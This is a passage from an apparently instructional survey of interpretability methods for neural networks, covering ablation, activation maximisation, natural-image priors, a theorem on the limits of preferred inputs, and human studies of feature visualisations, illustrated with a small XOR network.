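To test whether codes can reveal groups that aren't in the labels, Venter merged the digits into five pairs, such as "0 or 1" and "2 or 3", and trained a network to recognise only the pairs. In the last hidden layer, the large code groups still mostly separated the original digits. The evidence is visual, based on averages of five images per group, with no count of how many images were in the wrong group. The result suggests that averaging the images within each code group separately could avoid blurred averages.

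### The examples that activate a unit most

A common alternative is to show the few inputs with the highest activations. These are real images, so they are not blurred, and unlike on/off codes they reflect how strongly the unit responds. But they cover only the top of the unit's range. In the XOR network, the top example for h1 is (1, 1), with an activation of 2. The network outputs 0 for this input because h2 cancels h1. The inputs for which h1 produces a "yes", (1, 0) and (0, 1), fall in the middle of its range.

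Larger networks show the same problem. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a unit in an image classifier that responds most strongly to images related to snow and less strongly to images related to dogs. To show the whole range, it divides the activations into eight equal intervals and plots the share of each class in every interval. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which describes units automatically, found that its descriptions of units in convolutional networks usually fitted the top 0.1% of images, but that images sampled from the top 1% or 5% often showed quite different things.

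Examples from the middle of a unit's activation range can reveal what the top examples miss, such as a known bias in one model described in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024). The choice of data also matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the top sentences for a single unit of a language model suggested different meanings in different datasets.

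### Switching a unit off

None of these displays shows whether a unit affects the network's output. Ablation tests this by fixing the unit's activation, usually at zero, and measuring how the output changes.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to find out whether selective units matter more. They defined selectivity as

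(μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

where μmax is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μrest is its average over the other classes. A value of 1 means that only one class activates the unit, and 0 means that the averages are equal. The table below applies this to the XOR network, adding the earlier h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2), whose outgoing weight is zero:

| Unit | Selectivity | Outputs for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) after ablation |
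| --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, −2 |
| h2 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| h3 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

By this measure h1 is not selective at all, yet without it the network never outputs "yes". Removing h3, which is perfectly selective, makes no difference. Morcos and colleagues found something similar in an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had little effect.

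However, overall performance can hide damage to a single class. In convolutional networks, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely changes average accuracy, but found that it often significantly damages a few classes. For example, ablating a unit that responded to beds greatly reduced recognition of bed-related scenes. One could directly test the claim about units 6 and 8 in the digit network of Yerrapati and colleagues by switching them off and measuring accuracy on zeros separately from the other digits.

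The result also depends on the value the unit is fixed at. The average activation of h2 over the four XOR inputs is 0.25. Fixing h2 at this average gives outputs of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which puts (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly on the cut-off, whereas fixing it at zero leaves both clearly at "yes". Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks, fixing units at their average harmed performance more than fixing them at zero.

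A unit can also seem unimportant because another does the same job. Suppose the XOR network had an exact copy of h2, also with an outgoing weight of −2. Removing either one would change no decision, but removing both would turn XOR into OR. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such a pair in the first hidden layer of a small MLP trained on digits. With both units removed, the network misclassified more than half of the images of one digit that it had classified correctly with either unit removed alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that in language models, normally inactive components can even take over when another is ablated. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no role. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because a layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

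## Searching for the input a unit prefers: digit networks of 2009

The real images that activate a unit most can leave its function unclear. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. The picture alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch, and the data set may lack the images needed to find out.

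In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues searched for the image that gives a chosen unit its highest value by adjusting the pixels directly, instead of relying on existing images. They called this method activation maximisation, and the resulting image is the unit's preferred input.

Parts of the idea were older. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, took a small fully connected network that turned the letters of seven words, such as "can" and "war", into speech sounds. Williams kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input until the output matched a given sound, which in effect produced a spelling for that sound. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, noted that such a search has no unique answer and that the result depends on the starting point. Berkes and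 Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, calculated the best input of a given size for units whose formula contains products of pairs of pixels. Erhan and colleagues applied the search to hidden units several layers deep, where the best input can't be calculated directly in this way.

### Two networks that learned without labels

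Both networks had three fully connected hidden layers of sigmoid units. The layers were trained one at a time on unlabelled images, which was then a common way to make deep networks trainable.

The first network was a deep belief network, a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a layer of inputs and a layer of hidden units, and the same weights connect them in both directions. A unit switches on at random, with a probability equal to the sigmoid of its pre-activation. Training adjusts the weights so that the patterns the machine generates resemble the data. The first machine's weights then stay fixed, and its hidden activations become the data for the second machine. The finished stack can run upwards, from an image to hidden activations, or downwards, from hidden activations to an image.

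The second was a stacked denoising autoencoder, in which each layer learns to repair damaged input. For the digit images, the training procedure picks some of the pixels at random and sets each of them to 0 or 1 by chance. From the damaged image x̃ it calculates

h = sigmoid(Wx̃ + b)

x̂ = sigmoid(Wᵀh + c)

and adjusts W, b and c to bring x̂ closer to the undamaged image. Simply copying the input would copy the damage too, so the layer has to pick up regularities in the data. The next layer does the same with this layer's activations. After training, only the first of the two formulas is needed, and it is the formula of an ordinary layer. The upward weights of the deep belief network define ordinary sigmoid layers too, so both networks can serve as multilayer perceptrons.

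Erhan and colleagues trained each kind of network on two datasets. The first contained 2.5 million digits made by randomly stretching and bending MNIST images, and the second contained 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels.

### The problem and the algorithm

Let z(x) be the pre-activation of the chosen unit for an image x. The preferred input is

x* = argmax z(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

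where ‖x‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is the average norm of the images in the data. Without this condition there may be no answer, because making an image more intense can raise z without end. For a first-layer unit the solution is the unit's filter, scaled to norm ρ. For deeper units the algorithm has to search:

1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
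2. Use backpropagation to calculate how a slight change in each pixel would alter z, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises z: x ← x + η ∂z/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
4. Rescale the image to norm ρ.
5. Repeat from step 2 until z hardly increases any more.

Despite its name, the method maximises the pre-activation z. The sigmoid rises with z, so the same image maximises the activation too. But the sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero, so maximising the activation directly would give very small gradients there.

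The same step size η worked for every unit in a layer. Pixel values could leave the range 0 to 1 once the search began, and when Erhan and colleagues constrained them to that range on the digit networks, the results were worse. They argued that the aim was a picture like a filter, which need not be a valid image. In their pictures, white marks positive values, black negative ones and grey zero.

The choice of norm can matter too. Berkes and Wiskott also used the average norm of their data, and showed that changing the norm changes both the shape and the strength of the best input for their units. They warned that the best input may be artificial and unlike anything the unit normally receives. One sign of this is a response far outside the unit's usual range.

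### The search on the XOR network

Without a condition on the norm, the output y of the XOR network is highest anywhere on its ridge, the line x1 + x2 = 1. Where the search ends depends on where it starts:

| Start | End | y at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | (0.55, 0.45) | 1 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0 |

At (0.1, 0.1) the gradient is (1, 1), so both inputs grow equally until they reach (0.5, 0.5). That point has the highest output but isn't one of the four XOR inputs. A reader who saw it as an image would conclude that the output prefers two half-bright pixels. The difference between x1 and x2 never changes, so it comes entirely from the random start. A search that starts at (−0.1, −0.1) never moves, because both hidden units are off and the gradient is zero.

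Fixing the norm at 1 restricts the search to a circle, which meets the line x1 + x2 = 1 only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two inputs for which XOR is true. Halfway between them on the circle, at (0.71, 0.71), y is only 0.59. If the starting values lie between 0 and 1, the search ends at (1, 0) when x1 starts larger and at (0, 1) when x2 does. But the match with real inputs depends on the norm. The average norm of the four XOR inputs is about 0.85, and with that value the two maxima are (0.84, 0.16) and (0.16, 0.84).

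When different starts lead to different maxima, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging them, keeping the one with the highest value, or showing them all. If the maxima are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither. Rescaled to norm 1, it becomes (0.71, 0.71), the worst point between them. Keeping one maximum would suggest that the output depends on a single pixel. Only showing both gives a reasonable idea of the function.

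Activation maximisation doesn't distinguish the two hidden units, and neither does a drawing of their incoming weights. With the input's norm fixed at 1, both units have the preferred input (0.71, 0.71), because a bias adds the same amount to z for every image.

### What the digit and patch networks preferred

Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the result with the highest value. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the highest values were close together, although they had expected several maxima because a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels. They concluded that either they were consistently lucky or the units of these networks tend to have a single dominant maximum.

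This evidence is stronger than one search per unit would be. In the XOR network with norm 1, nine random starts would miss one of the two maxima only about once in 256 attempts. But nine starts could still miss a maximum that few starts lead to, and the published comparison of starts shows only four third-layer units for each data set, all from the autoencoder.

The patterns grew more complex with depth. Some third-layer units of the digit networks preferred images that looked like distorted digits. On natural patches, second-layer units of the deep belief network preferred gratings (parallel stripes), while some second- and third-layer units of the autoencoder preferred corners.

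The deep belief network trained on patches also showed why looking at the first layer alone can mislead. Its first-layer filters lacked the small, localised stripe patterns that researchers usually expect from a good model of natural images, but its second-layer units preferred such patterns, along with gratings. Erhan and colleagues admit that they might have dismissed the model if they had drawn only its first-layer weights.

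They also tested whether each pattern was specific to its unit by feeding every unit's preferred input to the other units and recording all the activations in a table. They scaled the values to offset units that respond to very many patterns. The highest values lay mostly on the diagonal, which pairs each unit with its own pattern. The XOR hidden units would fail this test because they share a preferred input.

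*Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Reinbold and Westermann, 2020) reports that in convolutional networks, an input that stimulates one feature usually stimulates many others too, though less strongly. In the paper's example, a striped image activates a stripe detector and a cross detector equally. The cross detector would respond more to crosses, so its response to stripes reveals little about what it detects. This is compatible with the 2009 table, which shows that the patterns are mostly specific but does not rule out weaker responses in other units.

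### How training affects the pictures

The 2009 pictures come from networks trained without labels. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) went on to train a deep belief network to classify the deformed digits. After 7.5 million updates with labels, the pictures had barely changed, though the third layer changed most and the first least. From the first layer to the third, the units appeared to detect strokes, then parts of digits, then whole digits.

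For comparison, they trained a similar network with labels from the start, skipping the unsupervised stage. Its first-layer filters still showed localised features, but the preferred inputs in the second and third layers were harder to interpret. Most fully connected classifiers today are trained this way, so their hidden units may not show the clear digit parts seen in 2009. The comparison was made by eye, without a measure of interpretability. The 2010 paper also acknowledges that one image per unit can't show every pattern the unit responds to.

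### Where the search broke down

On natural image patches of 20 by 20 pixels, searches from different starting points no longer reached a single maximum. Erhan and colleagues attributed this to the greater complexity of larger natural images, but didn't test that explanation separately. The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, because each patch has 400 pixels and an MNIST digit has 784. Erhan and colleagues also doubted that a higher-layer unit would always have a simple description, and they expected convolutional networks to cope better with large images. Nguyen and colleagues later reported that searches from different random images often converge to similar results in convolutional networks.

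Searches from different starting points can agree without having found the best input. In *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) suspect that the reliable searches of 2009 don't carry over to modern convolutional networks, which are larger and mostly use ReLU. They show the difficulty on functions whose best input is known to be a white image. One function sums ReLU(x) over all the pixels, where x ranges from −1 for black to 1 for white. Any pixel that starts below zero has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't change, like the XOR search from (−0.1, −0.1).

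Another example has a false maximum. It uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero. With a factor of 0.1, the function of a single pixel is

f(x) = LeakyReLU(x) + LeakyReLU(−0.2x)

The value of f is 0.98 for a white pixel and 0.1 for a black one, but f also rises slightly from grey towards black. A search that follows the gradient from the dark side therefore ends at black, without detecting the much higher value at white.

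To reduce these problems, Linse and colleagues leave the network unchanged but calculate the gradient as if its ReLUs were leaky. In a convolutional classifier, with no smoothing applied to the image, this raised the average value after 500 steps from about 300 to about 330, so the ordinary search had not reached the maximum. The leaky gradient is not guaranteed to reach it either. In the XOR network at (−0.1, −0.1), a leak of 0.1 gives the gradient (0.1 − 0.2, 0.1 − 0.2) = (−0.1, −0.1), which points away from the maximum.

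### Sampling with one unit switched on

Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximisation with two other methods. The first works only for the deep belief network, because it uses the network's ability to generate images. It fixes ("clamps") one hidden unit at 1 and lets the other units in the top two layers switch on and off at random, each layer in response to the other. Every 100 rounds, it produces an image by passing the current pattern down to the pixels. These are images the network tends to generate when the unit is on, and one can show several of them or their average.

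For natural patches, the samples for a given unit showed roughly the same pattern. For digits, each unit's samples were of one or two kinds, so their average looked like a digit or like two digits on top of each other. Averages of real images blur in the same way.

Bayes' rule explains how the two methods are related:

p(unit on | x) = p(x | unit on) p(unit on) / p(x)

Activation maximisation looks, approximately, for the image x with the highest p(unit on | x). By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to p(x | unit on) / p(x), since p(unit on) is the same for every image. The method therefore favours images that are much more probable when the unit is on than in general, even if they are rare in both cases. Sampling from p(x | unit on) favours images that are common when the unit is on. If almost all the probability in p(x | unit on) falls on one image, both methods return that image.

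In practice, sampling produced images that looked like digits, while activation maximisation produced something closer to parts of images. Erhan and colleagues think the parts may describe the unit more accurately, because a sample also reflects all the other units that helped to generate it. The viewer has to find what the samples have in common or, with activation maximisation, work out which real images would contain the preferred pattern. Sampling also failed on the 20 by 20 patches, where it produced many different patterns for one unit and their average was meaningless.

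### Adding up the filters of the layer before

The other method, which Lee and colleagues had used in 2008, needs no search. It draws a second-layer unit as a weighted sum of the first-layer filters, given by the product W2W1, but usually keeps only the filters with the largest weights. Repeating the procedure with the second-layer pictures produces pictures of third-layer units. Erhan and colleagues kept 100 filters, a number they chose by eye, and pointed out that discarding the rest can give a misleading picture.

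The gradient shows when this shortcut works. Let w(j) be the filter of first-layer unit j, h(j) its activation, and v(j) its weight into the second-layer unit. For sigmoid units,

∂z/∂x = Σj v(j) h(j) (1 − h(j)) w(j)

The combined filter is the same sum without the factor h(j)(1 − h(j)), which is the slope of the sigmoid. This slope is 0.25 when h(j) is 0.5, 0.16 when it is 0.8, and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. If all the first-layer units stay near the middle of their range throughout the search, the slopes are nearly equal and the gradient points along the combined filter. Activation maximisation then ends at approximately the combined filter, scaled to norm ρ.

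The approximation fails if some units are almost fully on or off. Suppose one unit has an activation of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 1, and another has an activation of 0.99 and an outgoing weight of 4. The second unit's filter counts four times as much as the first's in the combined filter, but only about a sixth as much in the gradient. The units' slopes also change as the image changes, so a filter that matters at the start of a search may hardly matter at the end.

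The combined filter for the XOR output is (−1, −1), the same as Olden's scores. Scaled to norm 1, it becomes (−0.71, −0.71). This input switches both hidden units off and gives an output of 0, the lowest for any input of norm 1.

On the second layer of the digit network, the combined filters seemed to contain only parts of the patterns that activation maximisation found, and their pictures were less sharp. Erhan and colleagues had no objective measure and judged by eye.

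### From hidden units to classes and whole layers

The same search works for an output unit, where it produces a picture of a class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for a classifier with 1,000 classes. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty and maximised

S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S is the score of the class and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This change can alter the answer. For the XOR output with any λ between 0 and 1, the only maximum is (0.5, 0.5), because that is the point with the smallest norm on the line x1 + x2 = 1. The fixed norm of 1 gave (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead.

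A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^S for one class, where S is that class's score, by the sum of e^S over all classes. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score because a search can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the scores of the others. When they tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less clear. Nguyen and colleagues still see a reason to maximise the probability, because doing so favours what distinguishes a class from similar ones. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest", for example, probably also raises the score for "impala", a similar African antelope. The choice depends on whether one wants to see everything that raises the score or only what sets the class apart.

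Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) search for an image that reproduces a whole layer's activations instead of maximising one unit, a method they call inversion. The reconstruction shows what information about the original image survives in that layer. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) trains a second network to reconstruct the image, and recovers colours and rough outlines even from a classifier's final probabilities.

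Activation maximisation is still used, mostly on other kinds of network. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply it to convolutional networks and vision transformers. *SALVE* (2025) searches for images that activate a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a layer's activations using features, only a few of which are active at once. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses a model of the human visual system to generate images for single voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue that a scanner measures. On large colour images, following the gradient alone tends to produce unrecognisable noise that activates the unit strongly, so such methods often add preferences for smooth or natural-looking images.

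## Whether preferred inputs can be trusted

A preferred input shows where a unit's response is highest, but people usually want to know how the unit responds to ordinary inputs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked how well preferred inputs indicate this. They compared how a network processes preferred inputs and photographs, and proved a theorem about how much anyone can infer from a maximum.

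### How a network processes its preferred inputs

The comparison used Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each output unit stands for one class, so we know what it should respond to. If the preferred input of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, that input should activate mostly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does.

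Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random and generated ten preferred inputs for each. In every layer they measured how similarly two images activate the units, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both images rank the units in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They averaged it over pairs of photographs from the same class (r_same), pairs from different classes (r_diff), and pairs of a photograph and a preferred input for the same class (r_pref). The result for each layer is

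(r_pref − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A value of 1 means the preferred input for "cat" is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is. A value of 0 means it is no more similar to a cat photograph than a photograph of a pizza is.

The values were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. The low values extend to middle layers that respond to textures and parts of objects. Different activations in only the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have the wrong colours and still be a drawing of a cat. Some rise at the end of the network is unavoidable because the search is designed to raise the final output.

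Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly by repeating the calculation with new photographs of the same classes and with photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes. In both sets, two images of the same kind still had more similar activations than a photograph and a preferred input did, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, though preferred inputs may be much stranger than either set.

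The evidence covers only the output units of one convolutional network, so it may not apply to hidden units or fully connected networks. Passing the check would not prove much either. In the XOR network, the artificial input (0.5, 0.5) passes perfectly because it produces the same hidden activations, (1, 0), as the real inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), yet it suggests the wrong rule.

### Why a maximum is not enough

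The theorem applies to any network. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for an image x, with the activation and all pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. An observer receives the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, f_min and f_max. This is more information than a preferred input alone provides, and it assumes that the search found the true extremes. The observer may use any rule to predict f(x) for new images.

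One rule is always available: guess the midpoint between f_min and f_max. It is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can promise better if the observer knows only that f is a neural network. For every rule and every network f, there is another network with the same two extreme images and the same two extreme activations, on which the rule's largest error is at least

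(f_max − f_min) / 2

Two functions of a single pixel are enough to show why:

f(x) = 9.1 ReLU(x) − 9 ReLU(x − 0.1)

g(x) = 0.1 ReLU(x) + 9 ReLU(x − 0.9)

| Pixel value x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f(x) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1 |

Both f and g are small ReLU networks. Each reaches its minimum only at black and its maximum only at white, and the two networks have the same values there, so an observer receives identical information about them. But f responds strongly to every shade that isn't nearly black, while g responds strongly only to shades that are nearly white. Any prediction the observer makes for a mid-grey pixel will therefore be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them. The pair of functions in the published proof raises this minimum error to 0.5, but those functions take their extreme values over whole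 intervals, so a search might return a different image for each.

The observer could do better by knowing more about the function in advance:

| What the observer knows about f | Can the observer reliably predict f(x)? | Or at least whether it is closer to f_max or f_min? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
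| It is convex (curves upwards) | No | No |
| Its slope has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

General networks fall outside the last two rows because a large enough ReLU network can reproduce any function made of straight pieces, including f and g. Knowing that the network was trained doesn't rule out either function, since each is the best fit to some set of training data.

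The row for several inputs depends on the limits on pixel values. When pixels range from 0 to 1, the functions x1 and 1 − x2 both reach their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. If the input's norm is fixed instead, this ambiguity does not arise for first-layer pre-activations, because the preferred input is the unit's filter scaled to that norm, and the maximum and minimum pre-activations give the filter's size and the bias.

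The theorem concerns the worst case, so its practical importance is less clear. It doesn't show that training on real data often produces pairs like f and g, and Geirhos and colleagues leave that as an open problem. It also measures the largest error over all possible images, most of which are noise of no practical interest. Geirhos and colleagues reply that the counterexamples are very simple functions, of a kind that training could easily produce.

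They also tested the theory's prediction that more nearly linear units should be easier to understand. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the gradient turned during the first steps of the search. People had tended to predict a unit better from its pictures when the gradient turned less (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy). A second measure, based on how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to accuracy.

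Someone with access to a network can also deliberately alter it so that its preferred inputs are misleading while its behaviour on ordinary images hardly changes.

### Making the pictures look natural

Most work on improving preferred inputs has tried to make them resemble real images. The usual tool is a prior, a built-in preference for certain images. Nguyen and colleagues write the general form as maximising

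a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the activation and R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images. A common choice for R, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Other methods blur the image slightly at every step, or keep shifting, rotating and rescaling it so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

In the XOR network, such a penalty changes the preferred input. With the norm fixed at 1, subtracting a smoothness penalty of 0.5|x1 − x2| lowers the score of both maxima, (1, 0) and (0, 1), from 1 to 0.5. The point halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), keeps its score of 0.59 and becomes the new maximum. The picture therefore shows two equally bright pixels because of the penalty. The penalty also assumes that neighbouring inputs belong together, which makes sense for pixels but not for the columns of a medical table.

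A stronger prior is a generator, a second network trained to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the code has 4,096 numbers, and the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

G(h) is the image the generator produces from code h. The resulting images have far more natural colours and shapes, but little variety. They tend to resemble the few real images that activate the unit most.

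MACO, a method that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) evaluates, restricts the search less. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of photographs and searches only over the phases. This prevents fine noise from dominating the image, because the search can't strengthen the fine waves. *VITAL* (2025) also uses the statistics of real images to guide the search, and its 58-person study found the resulting pictures easier to understand than those from earlier methods.

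None of these priors solves the problem of units with several kinds of trigger. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give the example of a "grocery store" unit that has to respond to both shelves of fruit and shop fronts. A single picture may mix the two. Their remedy, which they tried on a convolutional classifier whose last three layers are fully connected, makes a separate picture for each kind:

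1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record the 4,096 activations that each produces in the second-to-last layer.
2. Reduce each list of activations to 50 numbers, then place the images on a plane so that similar ones lie close together.
3. Divide the plane into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and start a search from that average.

The pictures for the grocery store included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. For a hidden unit, the method starts from the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate it most. One weakness is that the user chooses the number of clusters, so asking for ten kinds of trigger always produces ten pictures, even if the unit responds to only two kinds. The starting image also supplies much of each picture's colour and layout. In the XOR network, an unrestricted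 search that starts at (1, 0) returns that point because it is already a maximum.

In all these methods, part of the picture comes from the prior. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, point out that when a generator draws a face, the face may reflect the generator's training rather than the unit's preference. A noisy picture is obviously hard to interpret, but a realistic one gives no sign of which parts the unit responds to.

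Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed in May 2026 to make this trade-off explicit. They look for a whole distribution of images instead of one best image. It should stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p(x), while the average activation reaches a chosen level. If s(x) is the activation, the solution is

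q(x) = p(x) e^(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is larger the higher the chosen level. With β = 0, the formula returns ordinary natural images. Suppose the four XOR inputs are the natural images, all equally likely, and s is the output y. With β = 2, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a probability of 0.44, and the other two have 0.06 each. The artificial (0.5, 0.5) has none, because it never occurs naturally. A viewer who drew a few samples would probably see both triggers.

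The obvious alternative is to show only natural images whose activation exceeds a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues proved that, at the same average activation, their method's distribution is at least as close to the natural one as the cut-off's is. In a test on artificial two-dimensional data, the distance from the original distribution at one activation level was 0.31 for their method and 0.42 for the cut-off, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The method is harder to apply to real photographs because no one has a formula for p(x), the distribution of natural images. Zhou and colleagues use a trained image generator in its place, so the generator's biases can still affect the pictures.

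Bladon and Bent, by contrast, avoided learned priors. They used a model that predicts brain activity from images to search for the image that would most excite a region known to respond to faces. All five searches produced face-like features, and the selected image had a predicted response of 0.34, about four times that of a face photograph (0.08). But the clearest face did not have the strongest predicted response, though they judged this by eye, on a few images for one region. They recommend choosing images by inspection instead of by activation. This gives better illustrations, but it also makes the viewer's expectations another prior, because someone who expects a face will choose the image that looks most like one.

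### Tests with people

Experiments can measure whether the pictures help people predict a unit's behaviour. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on hidden units, again in Inception-V1. Each unit in this test was a whole feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces across the image.

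Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The images were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' popular 2017 method. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs they were also more confident and, when they answered correctly, almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people.

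The pictures are meant to explain how the network handles natural images, so it is reasonable to test them with questions about photographs, even if this may favour photographs. Supporters of synthetic images had also claimed that these images separate what causes a response from what merely tends to appear with it, whereas a photograph of a dog's eye, for example, usually contains the rest of the dog.

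Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, and asked participants which version activated the unit more. Anyone who knows what causes the response should be able to tell. With 50 participants in each condition, the score was 67% for those shown synthetic images, about the same for those shown photographs, and 60% for those shown no example images. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have scored 63%. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with 260 online participants.

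| Experiment | Synthetic images | Photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| Borowski and colleagues, one example image only | about 65% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, online repeat | 65% | 84% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 67% | 66–67% |

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the original test to nine networks and 767 units. They compared photographs with synthetic images only on convolutional networks, because they found no accepted way to make synthetic images for vision transformers. Photographs helped more in every comparison. They also made the questions slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of activation.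 Accuracy then fell almost to chance with synthetic images and dropped sharply with photographs. Both kinds of example seem to explain the top of a unit's range much better than the rest of it, as one would expect from the functions f and g.

Even the scores above chance may not have come entirely from understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have been guessing, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently because they could find the answer by elimination, using the images that activated the unit least. The advantage of photographs is harder to explain this way, because it also appeared when participants saw a single strongly activating image and had no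 other images to use for elimination.

Better priors might still make synthetic images as helpful as photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* reports a test with covered photographs in which 174 participants chose correctly significantly more often with MACO's pictures than with those of the 2017 method. This result shows an improvement over earlier synthetic images, but it doesn't show that MACO's pictures are more helpful than photographs.

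### Pictures as hypotheses

Defenders of preferred inputs can accept most of these results, because they don't rely on the pictures alone. Olah and colleagues saw the method as one building block among several, and wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" (quoted by Geirhos and colleagues). On this view, a researcher uses a preferred input to form a hypothesis, then tests it in other ways, such as on real images or by ablation. A preferred input can also suggest triggers that are missing from the available data.

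Geirhos and colleagues take a similar position, recommending preferred inputs for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and always alongside other methods. The theorem doesn't rule out this use, because it covers only observers who have only the extremes. For example, the preferred input shared by f and g suggests that both units detect white, but a single measurement at mid-grey, where f gives 0.95 and g gives 0.05, shows that this is a poor description of f.

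## Mapping hidden activity in two dimensions: digits and house numbers

To see how a whole layer separates inputs, one can treat its activations for each input as the coordinates of a point, called the input's representation, and look at which points lie close together. A picture of a single unit doesn't show this.

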